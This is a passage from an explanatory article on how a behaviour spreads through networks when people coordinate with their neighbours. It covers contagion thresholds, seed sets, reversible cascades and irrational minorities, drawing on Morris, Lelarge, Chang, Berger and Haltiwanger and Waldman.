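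B can still spread despite a few long-range links, however. In another of Morris's examples, agents on a line interact with everyone up to r places away and also belong to a hierarchy in which each has m subordinates. The contagion threshold is at least r/(2r + m + 1). With r = 50 and m = 2, this bound is 50/103, or about 0.49, even though the number of people within n steps of an agent grows exponentially with n.

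### Why the threshold never exceeds one half

The contagion threshold is at most one half, however the agents are linked. Morris proved this by placing the agents in a suitable order. Procaccia (2026) gives a shorter proof in the Harvard lecture slides *Cascade Models*, by counting the links between agents with different behaviours.

Suppose q is above one half and a finite group of seeds always plays B. A boundary link joins an agent playing B to an agent playing A. At the start there are finitely many boundary links, because there are finitely many seeds and each has a limited number of neighbours. We can assume that agents adopt one at a time, since this doesn't change the final outcome.

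1. An agent who adopts B has more than half its neighbours on B already. Its links to them were boundary links, and now they are not.
2. Its links to neighbours still on A become boundary links. There are fewer of these, because they go to less than half its neighbours.
3. So each adoption lowers the number of boundary links by at least one. The number can't fall below zero, and the cascade stops.

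The proof also limits the size of the cascade. If the seeds have 80 links to other agents between them, they can convert at most 80 agents, however large the network is. The argument already assumes that the seeds never abandon B, so more commitment would make no difference. B can spread further only if there are more seeds or q is lower.

The bound applies to finite groups. A small share of an infinite population is an infinite number of people, who can do more than a finite group when q is below one half. Morris discusses a version in which every agent independently starts on B with some small probability. Drawing on Lee and Valentinyi's result for large finite grids, Morris suggests that the critical value for the square grid would then be one half instead of one quarter. Chance produces a large cluster of adopters somewhere on the grid, and the cluster can grow by joining stray adopters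 along its edges.

### How the worse behaviour can spread

A behaviour with q of at most one half is risk-dominant, but it need not be the one that makes people better off. Game theorists often illustrate this with a "stag hunt", in which two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

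Suppose everyone hunts hare, and let B be hunting stag. Morris's formula for q, given in the first section, compares the losses from the two possible mistakes. Hunting stag next to a hare hunter gives 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. Hunting hare next to a stag hunter gives 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. So

q = 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4.

This threshold is above one half, so no finite group of stag hunters can convert an infinite population on any network, even though everyone would gain from the change. On a line, an agent at the edge of a block of stag hunters has one neighbour who hunts stag and one who hunts hare. Hunting stag gives that agent 4 in total and hunting hare gives 6, so the block never grows, however many committed stag hunters it contains.

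If everyone starts by hunting stag and B is hunting hare, the two losses swap roles and q is 1/4. On the infinite line, a single permanent hare hunter then converts everybody, because each agent with one hare-hunting neighbour gets 4 from hunting stag and 6 from hunting hare. Each agent got 8 from its two neighbours before the cascade and gets 6 afterwards.

When everyone sees everyone else, the same asymmetry appears as a difference in critical mass. Committed stag hunters would have to make up three quarters of the population to convert the rest, while committed hare hunters would need only one quarter. Success in this game therefore depends mainly on how much a player loses by acting differently from the others. A committed minority may fail to spread a better behaviour even when a minority of the same size could spread a worse but safer one.

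### Random networks

Morris's results apply to a network whose links are known. Lelarge studies large random networks for which only the distribution of the number of neighbours is known, and asks whether one randomly chosen permanent seed can set off a "global" cascade. Such a cascade reaches a fixed share of the population, however large the population is, but need not convert everyone.

Small random networks of this kind contain some short loops, but in large ones they are rare, so the agents whom a cascade meets early on have only one neighbour on B. With ties going to A, as Lelarge assumes, such an agent adopts only if it has fewer than 1/q neighbours. Let D be the number of neighbours of a randomly chosen agent. The cascade can take off if

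E[D(D − 1), counting only agents with D < 1/q] > E[D],

where E stands for the average over all agents. The contagion threshold of the random network is the largest q up to which this holds.

The formula comes from following a random link to the agent at its end. Agents with more neighbours are at the end of more links, so the probability of reaching any given agent is proportional to its number of neighbours, D. If that agent adopts, it can pass B on to its D − 1 other neighbours. Dividing the left side of the formula by the right gives the average number of new links that each link in the cascade leads to. The cascade can keep growing if this average is above one.

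When everyone has the same number of neighbours, r, and r is at least 3, the threshold is 1/r. It is 1/3 when r is 3, and Lelarge proves that no large random network with a giant connected part has a higher threshold. If q is above 1/3, the only agents who can adopt B and pass it on have exactly two neighbours. Each of them adds 2 to both the left and right sides, while everyone else with any neighbours adds only to the right, so the left side can't be larger.

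When everyone has eight neighbours, the threshold is 1/8 on the random network and 3/8 on the grid with diagonal links, where agents' neighbourhoods overlap. Lelarge finds that among networks in which everyone has r neighbours, a random one is typically as resistant to cascades as possible. This doesn't hold for all networks. In an example where eight ninths of the agents have three neighbours and the rest have four, the threshold is 1/4 for a regular arrangement and 1/3 for a random one.

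Connectivity works in both directions. Suppose each pair of agents is linked with the same small probability, and let λ be the average number of neighbours. If k is the largest whole number below 1/q, the condition simplifies to

λ · P(D ≤ k − 2) > 1,

where D follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. For q = 0.15, k is 6, and the condition holds for λ between just over 1 and about 7.5. Below this range the network consists mostly of small, separate pieces, or of thin chains that one well-connected agent can block. Above it, most agents have so many neighbours that one adopter among them makes no difference. If q is between 1/4 and 1/3, then k is 3 and the left side becomes λ(1 + λ)e^(−λ), which never rises above 0.84. A single seed therefore fails at every level of connectivity, which is why the threshold for these networks never exceeds 1/4.

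Near the lower end of the range, global cascades are small and grow steadily as λ rises. Near the upper end, they become rarer as λ rises, but those that occur reach almost everyone who is connected. A population there can undergo many shocks with no visible effect, then flip after one that looked no different.

The sociologist Duncan Watts found this "cascade window" in 2002. *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (Watts and Dodds, 2009) examines whether more seeds would widen it. In an ordinary random network, ten seeds are more likely than one to hit the connected set of easily converted agents, if such a set exists. If it doesn't, no fixed number of seeds will start a large cascade in a large enough network.

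Watts and Dodds then simulated networks made up of overlapping or linked groups, such as workplaces and clubs. In these networks, ten seeds from one close-knit group could start global cascades when agents had, on average, ten times as many neighbours as an agent can have and still be converted by a single adopter. Ten seeds scattered at random did less well. Members of a close-knit group have contacts in common, so together they can convert people who need several adopting neighbours. Everyone who adopted B in the simulations kept it permanently, so the results do not show whether the group would have kept B if its members could switch back.

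### The seed share needed when single seeds fail

A fixed share of the population may be enough to spread a behaviour when no fixed number of seeds is. *Marketing in a random network* (Amini, Draief and Lelarge, 2008) calculates the outcome when a marketer forces a random share p of agents to play B for ever. The outcome can be worked out by hand for a large random network in which everyone has four neighbours and q is 0.4, so an agent needs two neighbours on B to adopt it.

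Pick an agent and one of its neighbours. Let h be the probability that the neighbour ends up on B without any help from the agent. The neighbour has three other neighbours, and because short loops are rare, each of them is on B independently with the same probability h. The neighbour is on B if it is a seed or if at least two of those three are on B:

h = p + (1 − p)(3h² − 2h³).

This is the equation already solved for the crowd with varied thresholds, so the critical mass is again 1/9. With 10% seeds, h is 1/6, and an agent with four neighbours has about a 13% chance of adopting. The final share on B is 10% plus 13% of the remaining 90%, or about 22%. With slightly more than 11.1% seeds, almost everyone adopts. If every agent could see the whole population, q = 0.4 would require 40% seeds. Fewer seeds are enough when neighbourhoods are small, because some agents happen to have two seeds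 among their four neighbours, and these agents then help to convert others.

Amini and colleagues prove that such a critical share exists on these networks whenever an agent can adopt with two or more neighbours still on A. That condition fails in the four-neighbour network if q is 0.6, because an agent then needs three neighbours on B. The equation becomes h = p + (1 − p)h³, which has a solution below 1 until p reaches 2/3. Adoption now grows gradually with the seed share instead of jumping, and seeding half the population brings only about 75% of it onto B. Raising q from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the share of random seeds needed for full adoption from 11% to 67%.

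In random networks where the number of neighbours varies, Lelarge finds that for q above 1/4, the critical seed share falls as the average number of neighbours rises to about two, then increases. Highly connected agents block the small cascades around individual seeds until there are enough seeds for these cascades to merge. Once they merge, higher connectivity makes the final cascade larger. A campaign in a well-connected population may therefore show almost no results until shortly before it succeeds.

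### The smallest seed set in a finite network

Random placement uses more seeds than necessary if the planner knows the network. In a finite network, the boundary argument gives a lower limit on the number of permanent seeds needed to convert everyone when q is above one half. If nobody has more than d neighbours, each seed starts with at most d boundary links and each later adoption removes at least one, so the seeds must make up at least 1/(d + 1) of the population.

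The limit is tighter when every agent has exactly four neighbours. An adopting agent has at least three neighbours on B and at most one on A, so each adoption removes at least two boundary links. There can then be at most two converts per seed, so at least a third of the population must be seeds for B to reach everyone. In the random network with q = 0.6, random placement requires two thirds of the population to be seeds, and even perfect placement could at most halve that share.

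Chang and Lyuu (2018), in *On irreversible dynamic monopolies in general graphs*, work from the other side and ask how many seeds are always enough if the planner places them well. Their name for a seed set that converts everyone under permanent adoption is an "irreversible dynamo". If agents adopt when more than half their neighbours are on B, half the population, rounded up, is enough on any connected network with two-way links. Their proof constructs the seed set:

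1. Divide the population into two sides so that nobody has more neighbours on their own side than on the other. One way to get there is to keep moving people who do. Each move increases the number of links between the sides, so the moves must come to an end.
2. Make one side the seeds. On the other side, anyone with more than half their neighbours among the seeds adopts at once. Anyone with exactly half adopts as soon as one neighbour on their own side has done so. B therefore spreads through every connected cluster on that side that has at least one member with more than half.
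3. Choose the division so that at most one cluster, on either side, consists entirely of people with exactly half. One extra seed in that cluster, if it exists, starts it off.

Either side works as the seed set, so the planner can take the smaller one. With the extra seed, this set contains at most half the population, rounded up. No smaller general bound is possible, because the planner needs exactly that many seeds when everyone is linked to everyone. For networks with one-way links, Chang and Lyuu prove that two thirds of the population is always enough. If agents adopt when exactly half of their neighbours have adopted, half the population is enough.

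These bounds are worst cases. In a star, where everyone is linked only to a central agent, a single seed at the center converts everyone at any q. In computer science, the same bounds describe how many faulty processors, placed by an adversary, can corrupt a whole system. There, the fully linked network's resistance is an advantage.

To check whether a given seed set works, one only has to run the cascade. Higgins and Sabarwal (2023), in *Control and spread of contagion in networks with global effects*, also give a fast way to find the largest q at which a given set converts everyone. They run the cascade until it stalls, lower q just enough to restart it, and repeat until everyone has adopted. In the eight-agent example of the previous section, the two seeds convert a and b at q = 2/3, and the cascade then stalls at c, which has one neighbour in three on B. Lowering q to 1/3 converts c and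 then everyone else, so 1/3 is the largest q at which these seeds convert everyone. This method checks at most as many groups as there are non-seeds, whereas a direct search for cohesive groups could mean checking every possible subset.

Higgins and Sabarwal used the method on simulated networks of 1,000 agents, in which a few agents had very many links. More links per agent made it harder for a random seed set of a given size to convert everyone. In some versions, agents also responded to how common B was in the whole population. When this global influence was at full strength, seeding 40% of a sparsely or moderately linked network was enough to spread B to everyone, whatever the value of q.

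Finding the best seeds is much harder than checking a given set. A population of 1,000 has more than 10²³ possible groups of ten. Chang and Lyuu prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee a seed set smaller than about ½ ln N times the size of the smallest one, where N is the population size. For 1,000 people, this factor is about 3.5. They prove this by converting another problem known to be hard, finding the smallest group such that everyone is in it or linked to someone in it, into a problem of choosing seeds.

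Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos studied a related problem, in which a planner has a fixed number of seeds and wants as many adopters as possible. According to Chang and Lyuu, the three found that this problem is also hard to approximate in some networks with one-way links, but that good approximations exist for several models with randomness. In one such model, each agent's threshold is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the planner doesn't know it. The planner can add seeds one at a time, each time picking the agent who most increases the expected number of adopters. With k seeds, each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible result, so after k picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of that result, or about 37%. The planner therefore gets at least about 63% of the best possible spread, minus a small error from estimating the spread.

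This guarantee relies on diminishing returns, which means that a seed never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. This holds on average when thresholds are random, but need not hold when they are fixed and known. If an agent needs two neighbours on B, the first seed beside it may add nothing, while the second converts the agent and perhaps everyone beyond it. A planner who picks seeds one at a time can't tell which first seeds will become useful once a second is added.

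## What happens when the seeds are free to revert

When a cascade from permanent seeds stops, the seeds may still revert if they are allowed to. The other adopters switched to B because it was a best response, and it remains one because the share of their neighbours on B has not fallen since. The seeds were fixed on B whether or not it was a best response for them. Whether the change lasts once the seeds can choose depends on how many of their neighbours have adopted B.

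### Checking the seeds

F is the final set of adopters, as before. It is an equilibrium if everyone in F has at least a share q of their neighbours in F and nobody outside it does. The cascade guarantees this for everyone except the seeds, because anyone outside F with at least a share q of their neighbours in F would have adopted. So F is an equilibrium exactly when each seed has at least a share q of its neighbours in F.

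A complete cascade always passes this test, since all of the seeds' neighbours are on B. A partial cascade sometimes passes too. In the earlier example with eight agents, the cascade stalls at agent c, but every neighbour of the two seeds is on B by then, so the four adopters would stay on B without any commitment.

A cascade can reverse completely if the seed is free to revert. Let x = 3 and y = 2, so q is 0.4. A seed has seven neighbours. Two of them have no other neighbours, and the other five are all neighbours of one another. The first two copy the seed in round 1. Each of the other five has five neighbours, of whom only the seed is on B, and one fifth is below q. The cascade stops with three agents on B. Only 2/7 of the seed's neighbours, or about 0.29, are now on B. The seed gets 6 from B and would get 10 from A, so it switches back as soon as it can. The two neighbours that copied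 it switch back one round later, and everyone is on A again.

To keep this seed on B, somebody would have to pay it at least 14 in the first round, when all seven neighbours are on A, and at least 4 in every later round.

Now suppose the two loners are also connected to each other. They still adopt in round 1, and the seed still goes back to A when it can. But each loner still has one of its two neighbours on B, which is enough to meet its threshold, so both stay on B.

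In general, once the seeds are free to revert, the set of adopters can only shrink, because nobody outside F wants to join and each departure makes B less attractive to those who remain. The final adopters are those left after repeatedly removing from F everyone who has less than a share q of their neighbours still in it. They form the largest group inside F whose members each have at least a share q of their neighbours in the group. The order in which agents leave doesn't affect who is left, for the same reason that the order of adoption doesn't affect F.

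When q is above one half, all the seeds may revert. For the stag hunters of the previous section, q is 3/4. Suppose a block of 100 committed stag hunters on an infinite line becomes free to choose. The hunter at each end of the block then switches to hare in every round, so after 50 rounds everyone hunts hare. A finite block on a square grid disappears too. The rightmost member of its top row has at most two of its four neighbours in the block, so there is always someone who will switch.

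Close-knit groups can sustain a behaviour on their own, though, so a committed minority that can't spread it may still leave it established in one place. In Morris's line of linked groups, a member of a group of seven has six of their eight neighbours inside it, which is exactly 3/4. A group of seven stag hunters would therefore keep hunting stag voluntarily, although they would never convert the group next door. Morris proves that the two behaviours can coexist in equilibrium whenever q lies between the contagion threshold and one minus that threshold, if the network meets the growth condition from the previous section.

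### A single push on a ring

So far the seeds have stayed on B until the cascade stopped. In the unseeded process, the agents who begin on B, called "starters", are free to revert from the outset.

On a ring with q below one half, one neighbour on B is enough to convert an agent. A single permanent seed therefore converts the whole ring. A single starter that is free to revert may or may not do so, as the table shows for agents numbered in order round the ring, all revising at once.

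| Round | Six agents, agent 1 starts | Five agents, agent 1 starts | Six agents, 1 and 2 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 2, 6 | 2, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | everyone |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | everyone |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5 | everyone | everyone |

With six agents and one starter, the odd-numbered and even-numbered agents take turns using B forever. With five agents and one starter, all five are using B by round 4.

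This happens because an agent is on B in round t exactly when it can be reached from the starter in t steps along the links, doubling back if necessary. On a ring of six, an even number of steps always ends at an odd-numbered agent. On a ring of five, going once round takes an odd number of steps, so after a while every agent is reachable at every round. *Dynamic Monopolies in Reversible Bootstrap Percolation* (Jeger and Zehmakan, 2018) uses the same contrast as its simplest example, showing that a cycle needs one starter if it has an odd number of agents and two if it has an even number.

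I would not read much into the success on the ring of five, because it depends on everyone moving at the same time. If agents revise one at a time in random order, the outcome on a ring of any size depends on which of the starter and its two neighbours moves first. If the starter does, it goes back to A and the cascade ends. If a neighbour does, which happens two times out of three, it adopts B, the two then support each other, and B spreads to everyone.

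Two adjacent starters succeed on any ring and in any order, but two starters who are not adjacent may fail. On a ring of six, for example, agents 1 and 3 produce the same alternation as agent 1 alone.

In Lelarge's example with q = 1/3, a free starter and two of its neighbours similarly take turns on B. Each of these neighbours has only one other link, so the starter alone can convert them. The next agent adopts B only if the starter and one of those neighbours are on B at the same time. If the starter is a permanent seed, this happens in round 2 and B then spreads to the whole network. A free starter is on A whenever those neighbours are on B, so this never happens.

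### Groups that need no commitment

A seed group is self-supporting if each member has at least a fraction q of its neighbours inside the group, because B is then a best response for every member from the start. Two adjacent seeds on a ring are the smallest example.

No member of the group wants to leave in round 1, so by the earlier proof no adopter ever leaves. The unseeded and seeded processes therefore have the same adopters in every round. Jeger and Zehmakan likewise prove that, in their setting, if every starter is sure to stay on B, so is everyone who joins later.

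The members still have to switch together. Suppose x = 3 and y = 2, and everyone on a ring is on A, earning 4. An agent who switches alone gets 0. Two neighbours who switch together get 3 each, less than before, because they match each other but no longer match the people on their other sides. Neither wants to go back, since a member who returned to A would get only 2. One round later their other neighbours have switched too, and both get 6. So two friends can start the spread of B by agreeing to try it together, if they can accept earning 3 instead of 4 for one round.

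How large does a self-supporting group have to be if it is also to convert everyone? Chang (2018), in *On reversible cascades in scale-free and Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, gives a construction that works on any connected network with two-way links:

1. Find all the agents with more than 1/q neighbours. These are the hard ones, because a single neighbour on B can't convert them.
2. Make each of them a starter, along with enough of its neighbours to reach the share q.
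3. Everyone else has at most 1/q neighbours, so one neighbour on B is enough for them. This includes the neighbours added in step 2, each of whom has a hard agent beside it on B. All the starters are therefore content, and B spreads from them one step per round until it has reached everyone.

If no agent has more than 1/q neighbours, any two adjacent seeds can spread the behaviour to the whole network. This extends the result for the ring to every connected network in which one adopting neighbour is enough to make an agent adopt.

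The group can be large if there are many hard agents, but there aren't many in "scale-free" networks, where most agents have few links and a handful have very many. If the share of agents with k neighbours is at most proportional to 1/k^γ, with γ above 2, the construction needs a share of the population that is at most a constant times q^(γ−1). For γ = 2.5, halving q cuts this bound by almost two thirds.

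### Waiting until the neighbours have joined

A group that isn't self-supporting can be enlarged into one that is, and Morris's theorem on infinite networks builds on this idea. If some finite group can spread B to everyone by playing it permanently, then some finite group, possibly a larger one, can spread B to everyone even when its members are free to revert. The contagion threshold is therefore the same whether or not the seeds are permanent.

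The proof is short. Let X be the finite group of permanent seeds.

1. X has finitely many neighbours, because each member has a limited number. B eventually reaches everyone, so after some number of rounds, K, all the neighbours of X are on B.
2. Let Z be the set of everyone on B after K rounds. Z is finite, because B can reach only finitely many new agents in a round.
3. Every member of X has all its neighbours in Z. Every other member of Z adopted as a best response, and the share of its neighbours on B has not fallen since. So Z is self-supporting.
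4. If the members of Z start on B with nobody committed, the process carries on exactly as the permanent one did after round K, and everyone adopts.

The theorem is about whether some finite group of seeds can spread a behaviour to the whole network. A group that succeeds when its members are committed may well fail when they are free to revert, as the single starter on a line does. The theorem does not cover partial cascades, which may unravel however long the seeds wait.

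The proof also shows that a seed can drop its commitment to B as soon as a share q of its neighbours are using B, provided that the other seeds stay committed until the same is true of them. Seeds can do this one at a time, and the cascade continues as though they were still committed.

How long a seed must be held fixed has little to do with how long the cascade lasts. When q is one half, a cascade along a row of 100 people, including a seed at one end, takes 99 rounds. But the seed's only neighbour adopts in the first round, and after that the seed no longer needs to be held fixed.

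Suppose the seed is instead linked to all 100 people in the row, who are also linked to the people beside them. The person at each end has two neighbours, one of whom is the seed, and adopts B in round 1. Everyone else in the row has three neighbours and needs two of them on B. So B spreads inwards from both ends, converting two people per round, and reaches the middle in round 50. The seed needs 50 of its 100 neighbours on B to stay on B, and it doesn't have them until round 25.

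By the end of round 20, the cascade has grown steadily to 40 adopters. If the seed becomes free then, it goes back to A, because 40 is less than half of 100. The people at the two edges of the advance now have only one neighbour in three on B, so they leave too, and the retreat continues until nobody is on B. If the seed becomes free after round 25 instead, it stays on B, and everyone is on B by round 50. An observer who saw only the rising number of adopters could not tell the two cases apart.

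One permanent seed is enough to spread the behaviour in this network, but the smallest self-supporting group has 51 members, the seed and 50 others. Morris's theorem is consistent with this because it does not limit the size of the larger group, which in a finite network could include half the members.

On large random networks, the two groups are nearly the same size when q is below the contagion threshold. Lelarge considers the largest connected set of agents whom a single neighbour can convert. Two neighbours in this set can keep each other at B, so switching both from A to B converts the whole set, and with it a fixed share of the population, even though nobody is committed to B. The result is an equilibrium, so it lasts.

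Lelarge also calculates how many pairs of neighbours, picked at random, it takes on average to start a global cascade. The average is below two for most levels of connectivity at which global cascades are possible, but it grows without limit near both ends of that range. Where the average is low, a pair of friends could upset the all-A equilibrium by accident, and making the seeds permanent adds almost nothing. Some agents may still remain on A after a cascade. Near the low end of the range, the new equilibrium contains one large connected block of agents on A and another on B. At higher connectivity, any agents still on A are in small, scattered groups.

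### How many more starters a finite network needs

When one adopting neighbour is not enough, a behaviour can need far more seeds if they are not permanent. The star is the extreme case. A single permanent seed at its centre always converts everyone, but if the centre is only a starter and everyone revises together, the centre and the outer agents swap behaviours in every round. To convert everyone without commitment, the starters must include the centre and at least a share q of the outer agents. With q = 0.8 and a million outer agents, that means 800,001 starters, whereas a single seed at the centre would be enough if it kept the new behaviour for just the first round.

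The difference is smaller on a grid. Jeger and Zehmakan study grids that wrap round at the edges, so everyone in a two-dimensional grid has exactly four neighbours. The numbers below are for an n-by-n grid and leave out lower-order terms.

| Neighbours on B needed to adopt | Permanent seeds | Starters, n even | Starters, n odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (for example, q = 0.4) | n | 2n | n |
| 3 (for example, q = 0.6) | n²/3 | 2n²/3 | 2n²/3 |

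On a 100-by-100 grid with q = 0.4, about 100 well-placed permanent seeds convert all 10,000 agents. If the seeds are free to revert, about 200 are needed, but adding one row and one column to the grid reduces this to about 101. With q = 0.6, seeding a third of the population is enough if the seeds are permanent, which is the lower limit from the previous section. If they are free to revert, two thirds is enough.

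The factor of two comes from colouring the grid like a chessboard, which is possible when n is even. Each square then has neighbours only of the other colour, so the state of the white squares in even-numbered rounds depends only on which white squares started on B. If a set of starters converts everyone, one colour contains at most half of them. If only those squares start on B, and they are permanent, that colour still ends up entirely on B, and the other colour follows one round later. So converting everyone takes at most half as many permanent seeds as starters that can revert. Jeger and Zehmakan prove this for every network that can be split into two sides with links only between them, as long as everyone has enough neighbours to reach the threshold.

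Odd grids avoid the factor of two when q is 0.4 for the same reason that a ring of five does. But this again relies on everyone revising at the same time. If the planner also wants no starter ever to drop out, about 2n starters are needed whether n is odd or even.

The treatment of ties matters even more. Suppose agents follow the majority of their neighbours. If a two–two tie goes to B, the numbers in the first row of the table apply. If agents instead keep their current behaviour in a tie, B is far harder to spread, and the smallest successful set of starters is about a third of the population, or more than 3,000 on the 100-by-100 grid.

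The computer scientist David Peleg, in work that includes *Size bounds for dynamic monopolies* (1998), asked whether a fixed number of free starters can ever convert a population of any size when agents follow the majority. According to Chang's summary of Peleg's results, the size of a group that converts everyone within two rounds must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the population. One might expect a similar bound for slower cascades.

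Berger (2018), in *Dynamic Monopolies of Constant Size*, constructs arbitrarily large networks in which 18 starters convert everyone to B in 20 rounds, even though every agent is free to revert. Agents keep their current behaviour in a tie. Fifteen of the starters go back to A in the first round. The other three stay on B throughout, and the cascade depends on them.

Everyone else in the network soon begins to "blink", meaning they are on B at least every second round. If half of a blinking agent's neighbours have settled on B for good, the agent will be on B within two rounds, and it will stay there because at least half its neighbours are always on B. It then counts as a settled neighbour for others. Settling spreads from the three steady starters to one agent after another until it reaches everyone.

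This result is striking, but we can infer little from it about real minorities. The networks consist of many copies of one 27-agent pattern, all attached to the same 19 agents, so some of those 19 have more and more neighbours as the population grows. The blinking also requires everyone to revise at the same time. If the 15 starters who want to leave revised before anyone else, only three adopters would remain. Berger also proves that under the same majority rule no finite group can convert an infinite network.

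At high thresholds, a small group of free starters cannot convert a large population, even with perfect timing. Berger shows that if the threshold q is above 3/4, k free starters can convert only populations of fewer than k² agents, whatever the network. A population of a million therefore needs more than 1,000 free starters, although a star network of the same size needs only one permanent seed. If q is above one half but no more than about 0.501, 486 free starters can convert some networks of over a million agents. When Berger wrote, it was not known whether a fixed number of free starters could convert arbitrarily large networks at such thresholds.

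Permanence matters much less in random networks with many links. Chang proves that if the average number of neighbours is at least a certain multiple of (1/q)·ln(e/q), then the smallest successful set is proportional to q times the population, both with and without commitment. In the proof, a planner picks starters at random, at a rate of several times q, so nearly everyone immediately has more than a share q of their neighbours on B. The planner then adds the few agents who don't, along with their neighbours, to the starters, and everyone is on B after one round. Commitment can therefore reduce the number of starters needed by at most a constant factor in these networks.

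### Seeds who want to play B

The freedom to revert matters only if the seeds would prefer to go back. Langtry and colleagues criticise the usual approach, in which the modeller picks the first adopters, as "somewhat ad hoc". They accept that an outside push is natural where a government or a firm picks the seeds, but in other settings nobody is there to give one.

They instead derive the seeds from preferences. Each agent has its own threshold, stated as a number of neighbours or a total weight of links, and the seeds are the agents whose threshold is below zero.

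Seeds with negative thresholds adopt B even when nobody else has, so they don't revert. Everyone begins on A, these seeds adopt B, and others follow. The process always stops at an equilibrium, because the seeds play best responses like everyone else, and it is the equilibrium with the fewest adopters. In the example with two loners and a close-knit five, a seed who got an extra 14 or more per round from using B would start by itself and never want to stop, and the two loners would stay with it.

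Langtry and colleagues find that equilibrium by identifying the agents who stay on A. They start by assuming that everyone does, remove each agent who would have too few neighbours on A to want to stay, and repeat until everyone left would stay. The same peeling procedure, applied to B instead of A, finds the survivors after a group of seeds goes free. With a small change, the procedure for A also gives the equilibrium with the most adopters.

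In one of their examples, a single agent always plays B. She convinces nobody, so the smallest equilibrium has one adopter. In a second equilibrium two more agents join her, and in a third everyone except two agents adopts. Best-response play from all-A never reaches either larger equilibrium, but if an outside push did, the equilibrium would last, since nobody would have a reason to switch back to A. So seeds with strong preferences are certain to persist, but they may be in the wrong place or too few, and temporary seeds from outside can compensate for this.

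I think the objection is right about partial cascades and matters much less for complete ones, where the seeds would stay in any case. The alternative also has a drawback, because the modeller has to know how strongly each person feels about B, which is harder to observe than who received a free sample. Tastes can also change. If an enthusiast's threshold rises above zero, the effect is the same as letting a permanent seed revert. The enthusiast stays on B if enough of its neighbours are on B. Otherwise it reverts, and the adopters who relied on it may revert too. Langtry and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change to one agent's threshold can leave everyone else where they were or undo adoption across the whole network.

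## Irrational minorities among players who reason about them

So far agents have only reacted to what their neighbours did last. People who know that others will stick to a behaviour regardless of the payoff can plan for it. In Granovetter's crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, people who knew every threshold could predict the whole chain, and all 100 could start rioting at once.

In a coordination game, this kind of reasoning never makes the seeds less effective. Ties aside, in every equilibrium where the seeds play B, everyone in F, the set of adopters the cascade would have reached, also plays B, and others may too. In the earlier example with eight agents, the cascade stalls at c, but c, d, e and f would all stay with B if each expected the others to play it. They can't work out by reasoning alone whether to expect that.

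### Copying the minority or cancelling it

In other games, players who reason may undo what the minority does. In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985) studied populations that mix "sophisticated" agents, who forecast well, with "naive" ones, who don't. Which group has more influence depends on whether actions reinforce each other, meaning that an agent wants to do more of something when others do more of it, or offset each other, meaning that it wants to do less.

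Suppose each agent chooses an amount, such as how much to produce, and measure every choice as a deviation from the normal level. A share s of agents are irrational and always choose 1 unit too much. Everyone else knows this and wants to choose β times the average deviation, D. Then

D = s + (1 − s)·β·D, so D = s / (1 − (1 − s)·β).

The table shows the result when 10% of agents are irrational. In the last column, an agent's loss is assumed to be the squared distance between its choice and its best choice.

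| β | Rational agents' deviation | Average deviation | Loss to each irrational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | +0.09 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| −4 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 1.18 |

If agents did not respond to each other, the irrational tenth would move the average by a tenth of a unit. With strong reinforcement, rational agents copy them and the average moves by more than half a unit. With strong offsetting, rational agents do the opposite and cancel nearly four fifths of the tenth-unit shift.

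Players who reason about an irrational minority can cancel its effect completely. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two identical roads and 30 of them always take the northern one. If the other 70 want the emptier road, 20 go north and 50 go south, so each road carries 50 cars, just as it would if no driver were stubborn. The stubborn drivers change this split only if there are more than 50 of them.

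Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, applied the reinforcing case to whole economies, where a firm may want to produce more when other firms do. They found that the naive agents have a disproportionately large effect. Economists have also tested the distinction with human subjects (see the section on laboratory experiments).

As β approaches 1, D approaches 1 for any positive s, so even a tiny minority moves everyone the whole way. *Interaction Games* (Morris, 1997) gives a network version of this case, based on work by Shin and Williamson. Each player picks a number and wants it to equal the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. On a finite connected network, all players pick the same number in every equilibrium. If one player is stubborn, everyone plays the stubborn player's number. This is because anyone playing the highest number is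 either the stubborn player or is averaging neighbours who must all play it too, and following the links eventually leads to the stubborn player. The highest number is therefore the stubborn player's, and by the same argument so is the lowest.

A single seed can therefore move a whole population when people can adjust by small amounts. When they must choose between A and B, they can't make small adjustments, so an agent whose neighbours are mostly on A stays with A. This is why the one-half bound applies to the choice between two behaviours but not to the averaging game.

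George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made a related argument about small departures from rationality, also in 1985. A firm that leaves its price unchanged after a small shock loses very little, because profit is nearly flat around its maximum, but many such firms together can have a large effect on the economy. Likewise, if the irrational agents in the calculation above choose 0.1 units too much instead of 1, their loss falls to a hundredth of what it was, but their effect on the average falls only to a tenth.

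Akerlof and Yellen's argument explains why a slightly irrational minority loses little by carrying on, and Haltiwanger and Waldman's explains how far everyone else follows. The two are connected, as the table shows, because where actions reinforce each other, copying by the rational agents also reduces the minority's loss from its mistake. *Bounded Rationality and Strategic Complementarity in a Macroeconomic Model* combines them in a model of a simple economy. Small departures from rational expectations have only small effects in that economy when firms' choices don't reinforce each other, and much larger ones when they do.

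In *Responders versus Non-responders* (1991), Haltiwanger and Waldman later used the broader terms "responders" and "non-responders" and applied them to near-rational behaviour, network effects and reputation. A permanent seed is a non-responder in this sense.

### How a small doubt spreads

These calculations assume that irrational agents exist and that everyone knows how many there are. In a coordination game, even a small chance that one exists can change how rational players act.

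Morris illustrates this with two investors, Row and Column. Investing costs 2 and returns 3 if the other player also invests, so each gets 1 if both invest, a lone investor gets −2, and not investing gives 0. Let A be investing and B not investing. B is a best response if the other player plays it with probability at least 1/3, so q is 1/3. Both investing and neither investing are equilibria.

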